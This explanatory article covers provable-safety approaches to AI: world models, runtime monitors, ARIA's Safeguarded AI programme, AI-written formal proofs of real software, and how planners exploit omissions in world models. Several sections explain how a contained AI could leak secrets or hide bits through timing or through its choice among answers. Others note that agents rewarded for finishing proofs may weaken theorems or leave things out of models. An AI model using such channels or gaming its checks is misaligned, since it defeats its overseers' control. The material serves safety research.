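2. It then needs 11² / (2 × 6) ≈ 10.1 metres to stop.
3. With the margin of 50 centimetres, the rule requires a distance of about 15.8 metres.

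In this model, a car that obeys the rule provably never hits the person. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 30.25 metres to stop instead of 10.1, and it hits him.

Manheim first wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Manheim published this, objected that the road might be slippery or the car might misread its layout. Manheim corrected his claim to say that such cars would not *cause* accidents, and left slippery roads to conventional engineering analysis. The proof also assumes that pedestrians follow certain rules. The corrected claim is about who is to blame for an accident, which matters to manufacturers, but a pedestrian can't use it to work out how likely he is to be hit.

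Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same exchange that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require the system to have a perfect measure of its own uncertainty about things it has never encountered. Manheim agreed with the general statement but did not agree that it defeats narrower proofs. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", so that researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. Manheim added the qualification to his title.

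### Monitors and backup controllers

The framework's supporters expect world models to be wrong sometimes. They want a monitor to compare what happens with what the model predicts, and to hand control to a simpler, safer system if the two diverge. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. They had no proven limit on the error, but the robot could beat most people, and a monitor could detect if the real ball behaved differently from the simulated one.

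Ammann also describes a design that avoids having to prove a powerful AI controller safe over long periods:

1. Engineers identify the states from which a simple backup controller can bring the system to safety.
2. At each step, the verifier predicts where the AI controller will take the system over the next two steps.
3. If the system will remain within those states, the AI stays in control.
4. If it would leave them, the backup controller takes over while it can still recover.

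For the AI, the world model then has to be accurate only over a short period, though the backup controller's ability to recover still depends on the model. A monitor can detect only changes in what it measures, so it may miss a secret leaking through timing. A backup controller can stop a moving robot, but it can't undo such a leak.

Ammann also recommends the framework only for areas where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to make chatbots safe. She intends it for AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but which can't "discover and exploit new physical principles in silico" (by computation alone). Rowhammer and GoFetch required no new physical principles, only a closer look at existing hardware, so an AI that meets this condition might still find a similar attack.

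### What an AI can learn and what it can affect

In 2022 Dalrymple distinguished between input and output side channels. An isolated AI might learn about the outside world through an unintended input channel, or affect it through an unintended output channel. Output channels are extremely hard to close because every computation takes time, uses power and gives off heat, and someone outside may be able to measure these.

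Dalrymple argued that a developer can close the input channels by running the program deterministically, so that the same inputs always produce the same results. The program must have no clock, network connection or source of randomness. Nothing outside can then change what it computes, so it gets no information beyond what its inputs contain. This is noninterference, with the outside world treated as the secret.

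One application is an AI that searches for mathematical proofs and interacts only with a theorem prover. Dalrymple is confident that this AI can't learn any virology through side channels if its training data contain none and it runs deterministically.

A critic replied that cosmic rays and hardware faults also affect computations. In response, Dalrymple cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours. Even the highest figures give 3 million × 20 / 1 billion = 0.06 expected faults in the whole run, and a random fault carries almost no information about life on Earth.

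This calculation covers accidental faults. A program that can run a Rowhammer loop can cause faults deliberately, although it would mostly learn about its own memory from them. AI hardware often isn't deterministic, which is a more practical obstacle. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 depends slightly on which two numbers the computer adds first. Dalrymple acknowledged that laboratories would not achieve deterministic execution without deliberate effort.

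An AI can also hide messages in its intended output, such as by choosing among several correct solutions. Ammann would prevent this by requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But this limit applies only to the content of the answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 response times, the AI can convey about ten more bits by varying how long it takes. To prevent this, the operator could release every answer at a fixed time, much as time protection pads each switch between programs.

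### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme based on these ideas. The programme started in 2024 under Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

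In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without it. ARIA redirected the money to tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and focused on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that developers had made high-risk systems openly available, which the programme had assumed might not happen. Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

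Some earlier work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on new kinds of world model, some of it complete. The largest new commitment is £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a deadline of 31 October 2026 for another round of proposals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

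In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that defenders have a natural advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending bits through wires. ARIA reasons that if engineers can specify what a system may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers will have no vulnerabilities left to find. But it excludes physical side channels from this claim, and one of its example projects, a verified TLS 1.3 server, excludes hardware and side channels. Yet Lucky Thirteen, a side-channel attack on earlier versions of TLS, required only sending bits through wires and timing the responses.

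ARIA's call describes side channels in processors as a further opening for attackers, and sets a long-term goal of extending proofs down to the hardware. It also warns that a project's threat model may omit real routes of attack, so ARIA sought an independent team to attack the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, the developers build and verify for six weeks, the attackers try to break the result for one week, and the developers review the attackers' findings in the last week. The attackers' task is to test the whole case for a system's security, including its assumptions as well as its proofs.

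## How faithful the models written by AI systems are

While ARIA was paying for tools to help AI agents write proofs, AI companies were already using agents to verify widely used software. AI systems write these proofs and, increasingly, the models the proofs rely on. A proof checker can confirm a proof of any length, but it can't check whether the model matches the real program and its surroundings.

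### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs call, such as zlib, which compresses data. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running code on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A short program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library.

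OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something else that the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
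3. Claude writes a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checks.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library and proves the statement for the corrected version. The developers penalise such changes and audit them, so that Claude doesn't simply rewrite a program until it has nothing left that could crash.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and every memory layout and response from the operating system that the model allows. Claude proved it for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times the length of seL4's original proof.

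Nobody has to read those lines. The trusted base is the harness, the exact statement of the theorem, the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer that runs the checker.

The Linux model covers only programs with a single thread, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time. In many real programs, one thread can release a piece of memory while another is still reading it. The model lacks this transition because it has no second thread, so a library that the theorem covers could still crash this way. Leaving out timing would not cause this problem, because the absence of crashes is a safety property.

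The proofs also apply to programs that few people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes OSS-Verify's developers as conceding that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most people also use them with glibc, a standard C library far more complicated than musl, which the verified programs use. musl's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V, while the glibc version used on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

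Leip's company, Zellic, and another company, V12, began work on a model of x86 programs in September 2026. They have since proved a property of complete runs of a program that uses glibc. They assume, among other things, that the processor is the one in their development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. A Rowhammer attack by another program would violate the last of these assumptions.

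### A second read from the same handle

Lim and colleagues see the greatest danger in the harness. They illustrate it with a small library that reads a block of data in pieces. A program opens the block and receives a handle, which records the block's size and how far the program has read. It may then ask for more bytes as often as it likes until it closes the handle. In simplified notation, the reading routine is:

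```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.size: return 0
    if len > h.size: len = h.size
    copy len bytes from h.data + h.pos to buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

The second `if` wrongly limits a request to the size of the whole block instead of the part that remains, `h.size - h.pos`.

The fuzz harness opens a block, asks once for 64 bytes and closes the handle. At that point `h.pos` is 0, so the whole block remains and the bug makes no difference. A prover can therefore show that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But a program that follows all the library's rules can do this:

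1. It opens a block of 64 bytes.
2. It asks for 40 bytes and gets bytes 0 to 39. `h.pos` is now 40.
3. It asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the routine doesn't shorten the request. It copies bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 lie outside the block.

Those 16 bytes could contain anything that happens to be next in memory, such as a password.

The harness determines what counts as a failure in the theorem, and it does this correctly, since a library shouldn't crash. It also stands in for every program that might call the library, but it models only one of them. The theorem therefore covers an enormous number of inputs but only one sequence of calls, so a run with two reads is possible in reality (it is in R) but not in the model (it isn't in M). The programs that call a library are its environment, just as the network is the environment of a server, so the omission is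 in the modelled environment.

This is easier to repair than most of the omissions in seL4's hardware model. A second read consists of ordinary instructions, which Theorem's description of RISC-V already covers, so only the harness needs to be improved.

### Harnesses for every legal client

Lim and colleagues propose a harness that treats its input as a list of commands. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a number to go with it, and the harness skips any operation that would break the library's rules. Every input then corresponds to a program that uses the library legally. They intend a proof about all inputs to cover all such programs.

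AI agents write these harnesses. One agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation. Another expresses the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read comes before the first open". A third writes the harness, and a final stage checks that the harness and the logic agree. The team built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs were public, and reviewed each one by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because their harnesses would have been too large to review properly.

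On average, the original fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones used 89.3%. For cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. The team found new bugs when it tested the libraries with the new harnesses.

Proofs about these harnesses will be harder to find. A prover can follow one fixed sequence of calls, but to cover sequences of any length it needs an invariant that every operation preserves. In the example, the invariant is that `h.pos` never exceeds `h.size`. The faulty routine breaks it on the second read, which moves `h.pos` to 80. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

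Their example harness still leaves out some legal programs. It sets the length of each read to a remainder after division by 64, so it requests at most 63 bytes, although the buffer holds 64 and the original fuzz harness requested all 64. It takes the size of each block from a single byte, so no block is larger than 255 bytes. It also keeps only one handle open at a time, although Lim and colleagues mention elsewhere that a program may have several. These limits don't hide the bug in the example, but the harness would miss a bug that appeared only when a read filled the buffer.

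*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a prototype with two independent checks on the harnesses that an agent writes. One checks soundness, meaning that the harness includes all behaviour that can occur, and the other checks precision, meaning that it excludes behaviour that can't. With the resulting harnesses, existing verification tools found errors already known from the history of two C projects, cURL and libuv.

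### Signal's machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied AI agents to libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines that contain the specifications and a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

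The team proved authentication, secrecy of the initial key exchange, forward secrecy, and post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become secure again after someone steals a user's keys. Earlier proofs had covered the protocol on paper or parts of its code. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

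The proofs concern a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs exclude key generation and assume that the underlying ciphers and similar components are secure. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages without contradicting the theorem.

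To check their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each bug violated one of the security theorems. This is good evidence that the model can represent errors of that kind, but the check can't reveal an omission from the model that also hides the effects of a bug.

The properties the team lists don't include timing, and forward secrecy doesn't cover it. Nasrabadi and colleagues found WhatsApp Desktop's leak only after adding a leakage contract to their model.

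### Models of real programs

In OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code, the theorem is about the machine code itself, so no AI system has to describe what the program does. In many other projects, an AI system first reads a program and writes a simpler model of it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic, where Boris Cherny asked Claude to formalise a set of programming tools and obtained 16 corrections from a few short prompts. The bugs were real, and even a partly wrong model can help find bugs, but proving that none remain requires a model that matches the program.

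The benchmark SysMoBench tests whether language models can write accurate models of real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. According to Tolmach and Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification, the leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the systems' code.

One task concerned Etcd, a database that runs on several servers. The servers use a published protocol called Raft to agree on the order of changes. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude for a model of Etcd's version of Raft, Claude produced essentially the model printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A proof about it would apply to Raft as published and would miss any error that Etcd's programmers had made in departing from the paper.

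Another task concerned ZooKeeper, a similar system whose servers elect a leader. The real program keeps only each server's latest vote, whereas the AI-written model kept them all. Suppose there are three servers and a candidate needs two votes. Server 1 votes for A, server 3 votes for B, and server 2 votes for A and then changes to B. In the real program, B has two votes and A has one. In a model that counts every stored vote, both have two, so A could win, which can't happen in the real program.

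AI systems make similar errors when they state theorems. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One program translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an agent wrote, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements matched the original mathematics.

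### Testing a model against the program

If a model can run, a tool can test it against the program it describes by giving both the same inputs and comparing the results. This is called differential testing. Suppose an AI system writes a model of the library above and assumes that the library's reading routine works as intended. A test with one read of 64 bytes finds no difference. With two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte block, the model returns 24 for the second read but the program returns 40, so the tool reports a mismatch.

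As with OSS-Verify's harness, the result depends on which sequences of calls the tool tries and which results it compares. If the program takes longer for some secrets than for others, but the model doesn't represent time, the program and the model can agree on every test. Someone could measure the program's timing, but the model has no timing to compare it with.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of testing as a check that takes little effort, but note that it doesn't prove the two equivalent. They prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because a programmer who finds an error in a rule can correct every translation that used it. When a language model makes an error, the programmer can correct only that translation, and the next one may contain a different error.

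*CompCert4Lean* (2026) is a favourable case. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code does only what the C program allows. Coding agents transferred the compiler, its proof and its definitions of C and assembly language from another proof assistant to Lean in six weeks. The new theorem gives the same guarantee only if the new definitions match the old ones. The project checked this with independent audits of the source code and extensive differential testing against the original compiler.

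Auditors could compare the copy with the original line by line because the original was already formal. Even a perfect copy would omit whatever the original definitions omitted. A hospital or a power grid has no formal original to compare a model against, and often nobody can run the real system on thousands of test inputs.

### World models from five language models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) studied models of situations instead of programs, partly because the guaranteed safe AI framework needs a world model before anything can be proved. They had five language models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) turn written descriptions into partially observable stochastic games. Each game lists the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of every outcome,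 and what each player can see.

The researchers analysed 410 first attempts from three groups of scenarios. Nine scenarios were simple games with known rules, for which the team had written reference models. Eleven were open-ended situations involving scarce resources, conflicting interests or limits on someone's authority. The other fourteen depended on cultural norms.

Each language model made three attempts at modelling each of the nine games, 135 in all. The team first checked whether each generated model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1, and all but one passed.

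They then compared its structure with the reference's over the first three moves, ignoring differences in names and order. Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, if a reference has 10 transitions and a generated model has 40, of which 8 match, coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32.

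The 134 valid game models had a mean F1 of 0.366, and only 28 matched the reference exactly. Most of the errors were additions. In a game where players could choose between two bids, Claude Opus 5 gave them four, although the instructions prohibited inventing bids, and produced a model with 101 states.

For the open-ended situations, 104 of 135 attempts passed the consistency checks. The errors were mostly omissions instead, with four of the five language models leaving out much of what the researchers expected but adding little. The table gives the averages for both groups.

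| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: exact matches | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 of 27 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 of 27 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 of 27 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

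The generated models contained, on average, only 30% to 77% of the required number of players, depending on the situation. In a smaller comparison of valid models, all 11 of Claude's gave at least one player a choice of actions. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did, so a planner using any of the other ten would have no decision to make.

The researchers described each cultural scenario twice, once with the country named and once without. Naming the country changed the structure of what most of the language models wrote, but hardly changed their scores on an automatic checklist of required content. In a scenario about power in a workplace, Llama wrote a model with 8 states when the text named India and 16 when it named the United States. The researchers have not established whether these changes are justified.

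The F1 scores aren't reliable as error rates, because the same researchers wrote the scenarios and the references, and a different model of the same game can be just as good as the reference. For instance, a generated model may divide one move into two steps, which lowers its score even if the game plays out identically. All five language models did badly on the same two games, which the researchers suspect allow several reasonable descriptions. For the open-ended situations, the scores compare lists of features with criteria the researchers chose, so they aren't comparable with the scores for the games.

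The team also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, which probably made the results worse than these systems can achieve. Claude Opus 5 had a successor by September 2026. Human annotators have yet to judge whether the models represent the situations well, and nobody has measured whether the differences would lead a planner to make worse decisions. The study is good evidence that a model can run without being faithful, but weaker evidence of how often current systems leave out something important.

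### How omissions differ from other errors

A proof checker catches errors of logic. An impossible assumption, like the one about 3^x, takes a further check, but a verifier can do this using only the formal text, by testing whether any value satisfies the assumption. A reviewer can catch an invented bid by checking whether any sentence of the description supports it. An omission is harder to find because nothing in the model shows it, so the reviewer has to know the situation independently to notice what is missing.

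A model that gives the environment too much freedom only makes safety harder to prove, whereas an omission can make the proof easier. The proof about the reading routine succeeded because the harness never read twice. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem, and the same incentive would encourage it to leave things out of the model.

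Additions to a world model are harmless only if they give the environment more freedom. If the model contains a valve that doesn't exist, and a backup controller relies on closing it, the verifier could prove that the controller always prevents an accident when in reality it can't. The extra bids in Claude's game posed the same danger to any planner that chose one of them.

Comparing models from several AI systems could expose some omissions. Claude's models of the open-ended situations had far higher coverage than the others, so a reviewer who compared all five would have seen many of the missing elements. Comparison won't expose an omission that every system shares, and shared omissions are likely if the systems all learned from the same published descriptions, such as the appendix to the Raft paper.

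Benchmarks have a similar limit. SysMoBench can compare a model with running code, and Lim and colleagues can compare a harness with a library's documented functions, but Djaffal and colleagues had to decide for themselves what a model of an open-ended situation should contain. If they and the language model both overlooked something, the omission would not lower the score.

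## How an AI-built world model could omit a causal channel

A causal channel is a route by which an action or event changes or reveals something elsewhere. Rowhammer uses a channel between neighbouring rows of memory, and a shared cache is a channel between programs that share no data. An AI system that writes a world model of a laboratory or a power grid must choose which channels to include, and a verifier can prove a plan safe only with respect to those. Nobody appears to have reported a formally verified AI plan doing harm through a channel its world model left out. The reasons to expect such harm come from the history of verified computer systems, accidents with unverified machines, and experiments in which an automatic search used physical effects its designers had not considered.

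### An automated laboratory

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a laboratory where robots carry out chemistry experiments. The system first simulates each experiment in a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory. The twin enforces rules about how much each container holds, how much room moving parts need and which chemicals must not meet. These rules draw on *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for such laboratories. An AI that plans experiments for the robots could write a model with similar rules and still leave out something an observer can see, part of the laboratory's state, or a change that can happen there.

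Suppose the laboratory works for two competing companies, and neither may learn what the other is making. The model includes the reports each company receives but not how long each waits for a shared instrument. If one compound needs 20 minutes on the instrument and another needs 40, a company whose sample is next in the queue can work out which one its competitor has ordered. The cache channel in the seL4 experiments also leaked information through the timing of a shared resource, but over much shorter intervals.

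The model may also record the contents of every container but not what has dripped onto the floor, partly because sensors can miss it. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that the lidar and force sensors on laboratory robots can't detect small hazards such as vials, contaminated gloves or spillages, and that a robot may drop a vial without registering it. The model then still shows a clean floor, and a plan based on it can send a second robot through the spill.

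People can cause changes that the model leaves out. The University of Liverpool's *Human, please may I use the fume hood when you’re finished?* is about mobile robots that share equipment with human chemists. Suppose an extractor fan in the model runs until a robot switches it off, but in the lab a chemist switches it off. Vapour then builds up in a sequence of events that the model doesn't include, so even a simple safety property such as "the air stays breathable" can fail.

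A road accident in 2023 involved omissions of this sort, in a system that nobody had formally verified. A human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes the accident, based on an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi's software had been tracking both the car and the pedestrian, but apparently had no way to represent a collision between two other road users. The taxi lost track of her, hit her and stopped. It then had no record of a person underneath it, and it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. It set off again almost at once and dragged her 20 feet.

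### Differences between a chip and a laboratory

Omitted effects are harder to find in a laboratory building than in a processor. A processor has a documented interface, so seL4's verifiers could search a formal description of the ARM instructions for hidden state like the exclusive monitor. Anyone can also run huge numbers of random test programs on identical chips. A laboratory building has no comparable manual, each building is different, and nobody can repeat a test thousands of times if it might release a toxic gas.

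People and institutions make the task harder still because, unlike transistors, they change their behavior in response to the system. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the unforeseen consequences of an AI's actions affect the human social world as much as the physical one, so a model meant to veto harmful actions has to forecast what people will do. For example, chemists who notice that a robot always stops for them may start walking in front of it, which would invalidate an earlier estimate of the collision risk.

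In other respects the laboratory is the easier case. Its chemistry is in textbooks, whereas processor manufacturers keep their designs secret, and there may be no attacker looking for a way in. Many omissions are also harmless. Leaving out the sprinklers only makes a fire look worse than it would be. A model can leave out the heat from a robot's motor if the chemicals tolerate a wide range of temperatures, and probably the colour of the walls, unless a robot uses them to navigate by camera. Whether an omission matters depends on the specification and the plan as well as the effect itself.

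### Circuits that used hidden physics

The clearest examples of a search using causal channels outside its designers' models come from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) had a computer program design a circuit by trial and error, using a 10-by-10 corner of a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, using cells that each respond within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

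The program started with 50 random configurations, each 1,800 bits long. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, each at one of two frequencies, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the frequencies. It kept the best configuration and bred the rest of the next generation from high scorers, with random changes. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the circuit worked perfectly.

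Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. In the usual model of such a chip, cells affect each other only through their connections. An engineer could have used that model to prove that the unconnected cells were irrelevant, then broken the circuit by removing them.

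*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, using ten transistors and no capacitors. The score rewarded a strong output as well as the right frequency, because otherwise the search made no progress. Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. In related experiments, one circuit worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

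These searches could find unknown channels because they tested every candidate in the real world. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences to simulate. Similarly, an AI that plans entirely inside a world model can't deliberately use a channel that the model lacks, since nothing in the model responds to it. An AI that also learns from real results can, like the evolved circuits, come to rely on a channel that neither it nor its designers have identified. But even an AI that plans only inside its model can end up favouring plans that use an omitted channel, because the model leaves out the harm they cause through that channel.

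### Planners that exploit errors in a model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated maze that passes through walls because its learned model wrongly allows it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy, or rule for choosing actions, above another that is actually better. The main theorem covers large sets of policies, such as all those that choose among actions with adjustable probabilities. The model will rank at least one pair in such a set in the wrong order unless it ranks every pair correctly, or all the policies are equally good either in the model or in reality. This remains true if the set contains only policies that are close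 to the best.

The theorem doesn't say how serious the reversal is. To limit that, let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of outcomes. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and count a reversal as serious if the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than 1. Then no serious reversal can occur as long as the planner looks no further ahead than

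1 + 1/√δ steps.

With δ = 0.0001 the safe horizon is 101 steps, and with δ = 0.01 it is 11. If a channel missing from the model causes harm with probability 0.1 in just one situation, δ is at least about 0.1 and the guarantee covers only about four steps, however accurate the model is everywhere else. Someone unaware of the channel would calculate δ without it and plan much too far ahead. The result applies to finite environments and describes the worst case, so many planners will do better than it guarantees.

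Recent robotics research provides evidence that learned world models are too optimistic. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations of simulated tasks and altered the actions, for example by making the robot release an object too early. They ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, then used a published world model to predict the results. The model predicted success for 79% of one set of 484 failures, and on average it rated successful actions almost no higher than failed ones. A planner that relied on this model would have little basis for avoiding the failures, although this experiment measured only the model's predictions, not a planner's choices.

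Reports on the effects of such errors are mixed. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a robot's training can go wrong when it treats impossible imagined events as experience. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that a robot's policy can come to exploit small errors about depth or contact, so that its results improve in the model but get worse in reality. It also reports that such errors often did less damage than expected, perhaps because the situations in which they occurred never came up in real use. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in 30 trials of a single task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. Its planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step, which probably helped.

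### One plan out of a thousand

A small calculation shows how much the choice of plan can matter. Suppose a verifier certifies 1,000 laboratory plans, each with a probability of harm of at most 10⁻⁶. For 995 of them the figure is right. The other five use a channel that the model leaves out, and their true probability of harm is 0.1. Choosing a plan at random gives

(995 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

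which is 500 times the certified limit. A planner that always prefers those five plans brings the probability to 0.1, or 100,000 times the limit.

The planner will prefer the five plans that use the channel only if using it also raises their score. Suppose chemists normally let a flask cool for an hour before opening it, because hot vapour would travel through a shared air duct into the next room. The model leaves out the duct. The five plans open the flask at once, so they finish an hour earlier than the other plans with no apparent increase in risk.

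| How someone chooses the plan | Chance of choosing one of the five | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | about 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Best score, which has nothing to do with the channel | 0.5% | about 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Best score, which the channel raises enough to put one of the five first | 100% | 0.1 |
| Best score, which the channel lowers enough to rule out the five | 0% | at most 10⁻⁶ |

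Omitted hazards should generally raise scores, because precautions usually take time or money. If a model leaves out a hazard, the precaution against it has no benefit in the model, so a good planner will remove it. This can happen without any knowledge of the hazard or intent to harm.

Making dangerous plans rare gives little protection against a planner that searches thoroughly. If only one plan in a million uses the duct, choosing a plan at random adds a risk of 10⁻⁷, well below the certified limit. But a planner that can search all million plans, and gains an hour by using the duct, will still find the dangerous one.

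The verifier removes plans that are dangerous through causal channels the model includes, so any seriously dangerous plans that remain must depend on something the model got wrong or left out. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

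### How an AI modeller could miss a channel

Gaps in training data are the best-documented cause of such omissions. In the Cruise accident, one of the taxi's cameras showed part of the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software had apparently not been trained on images of a person trapped under the vehicle. The robot models that Xu and colleagues tested had also been trained on too few examples of what happens when a robot takes different actions from the same starting point.

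Consistent safety precautions can create such gaps. If chemists have always switched on the fan before opening a solvent, their records contain hundreds of openings and no accidents. A model trained only on these records may predict that opening the solvent is harmless even with the fan off. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the general point that predicting what usually happens differs from predicting what would happen if someone changed the conditions, and that safety often depends on the second.

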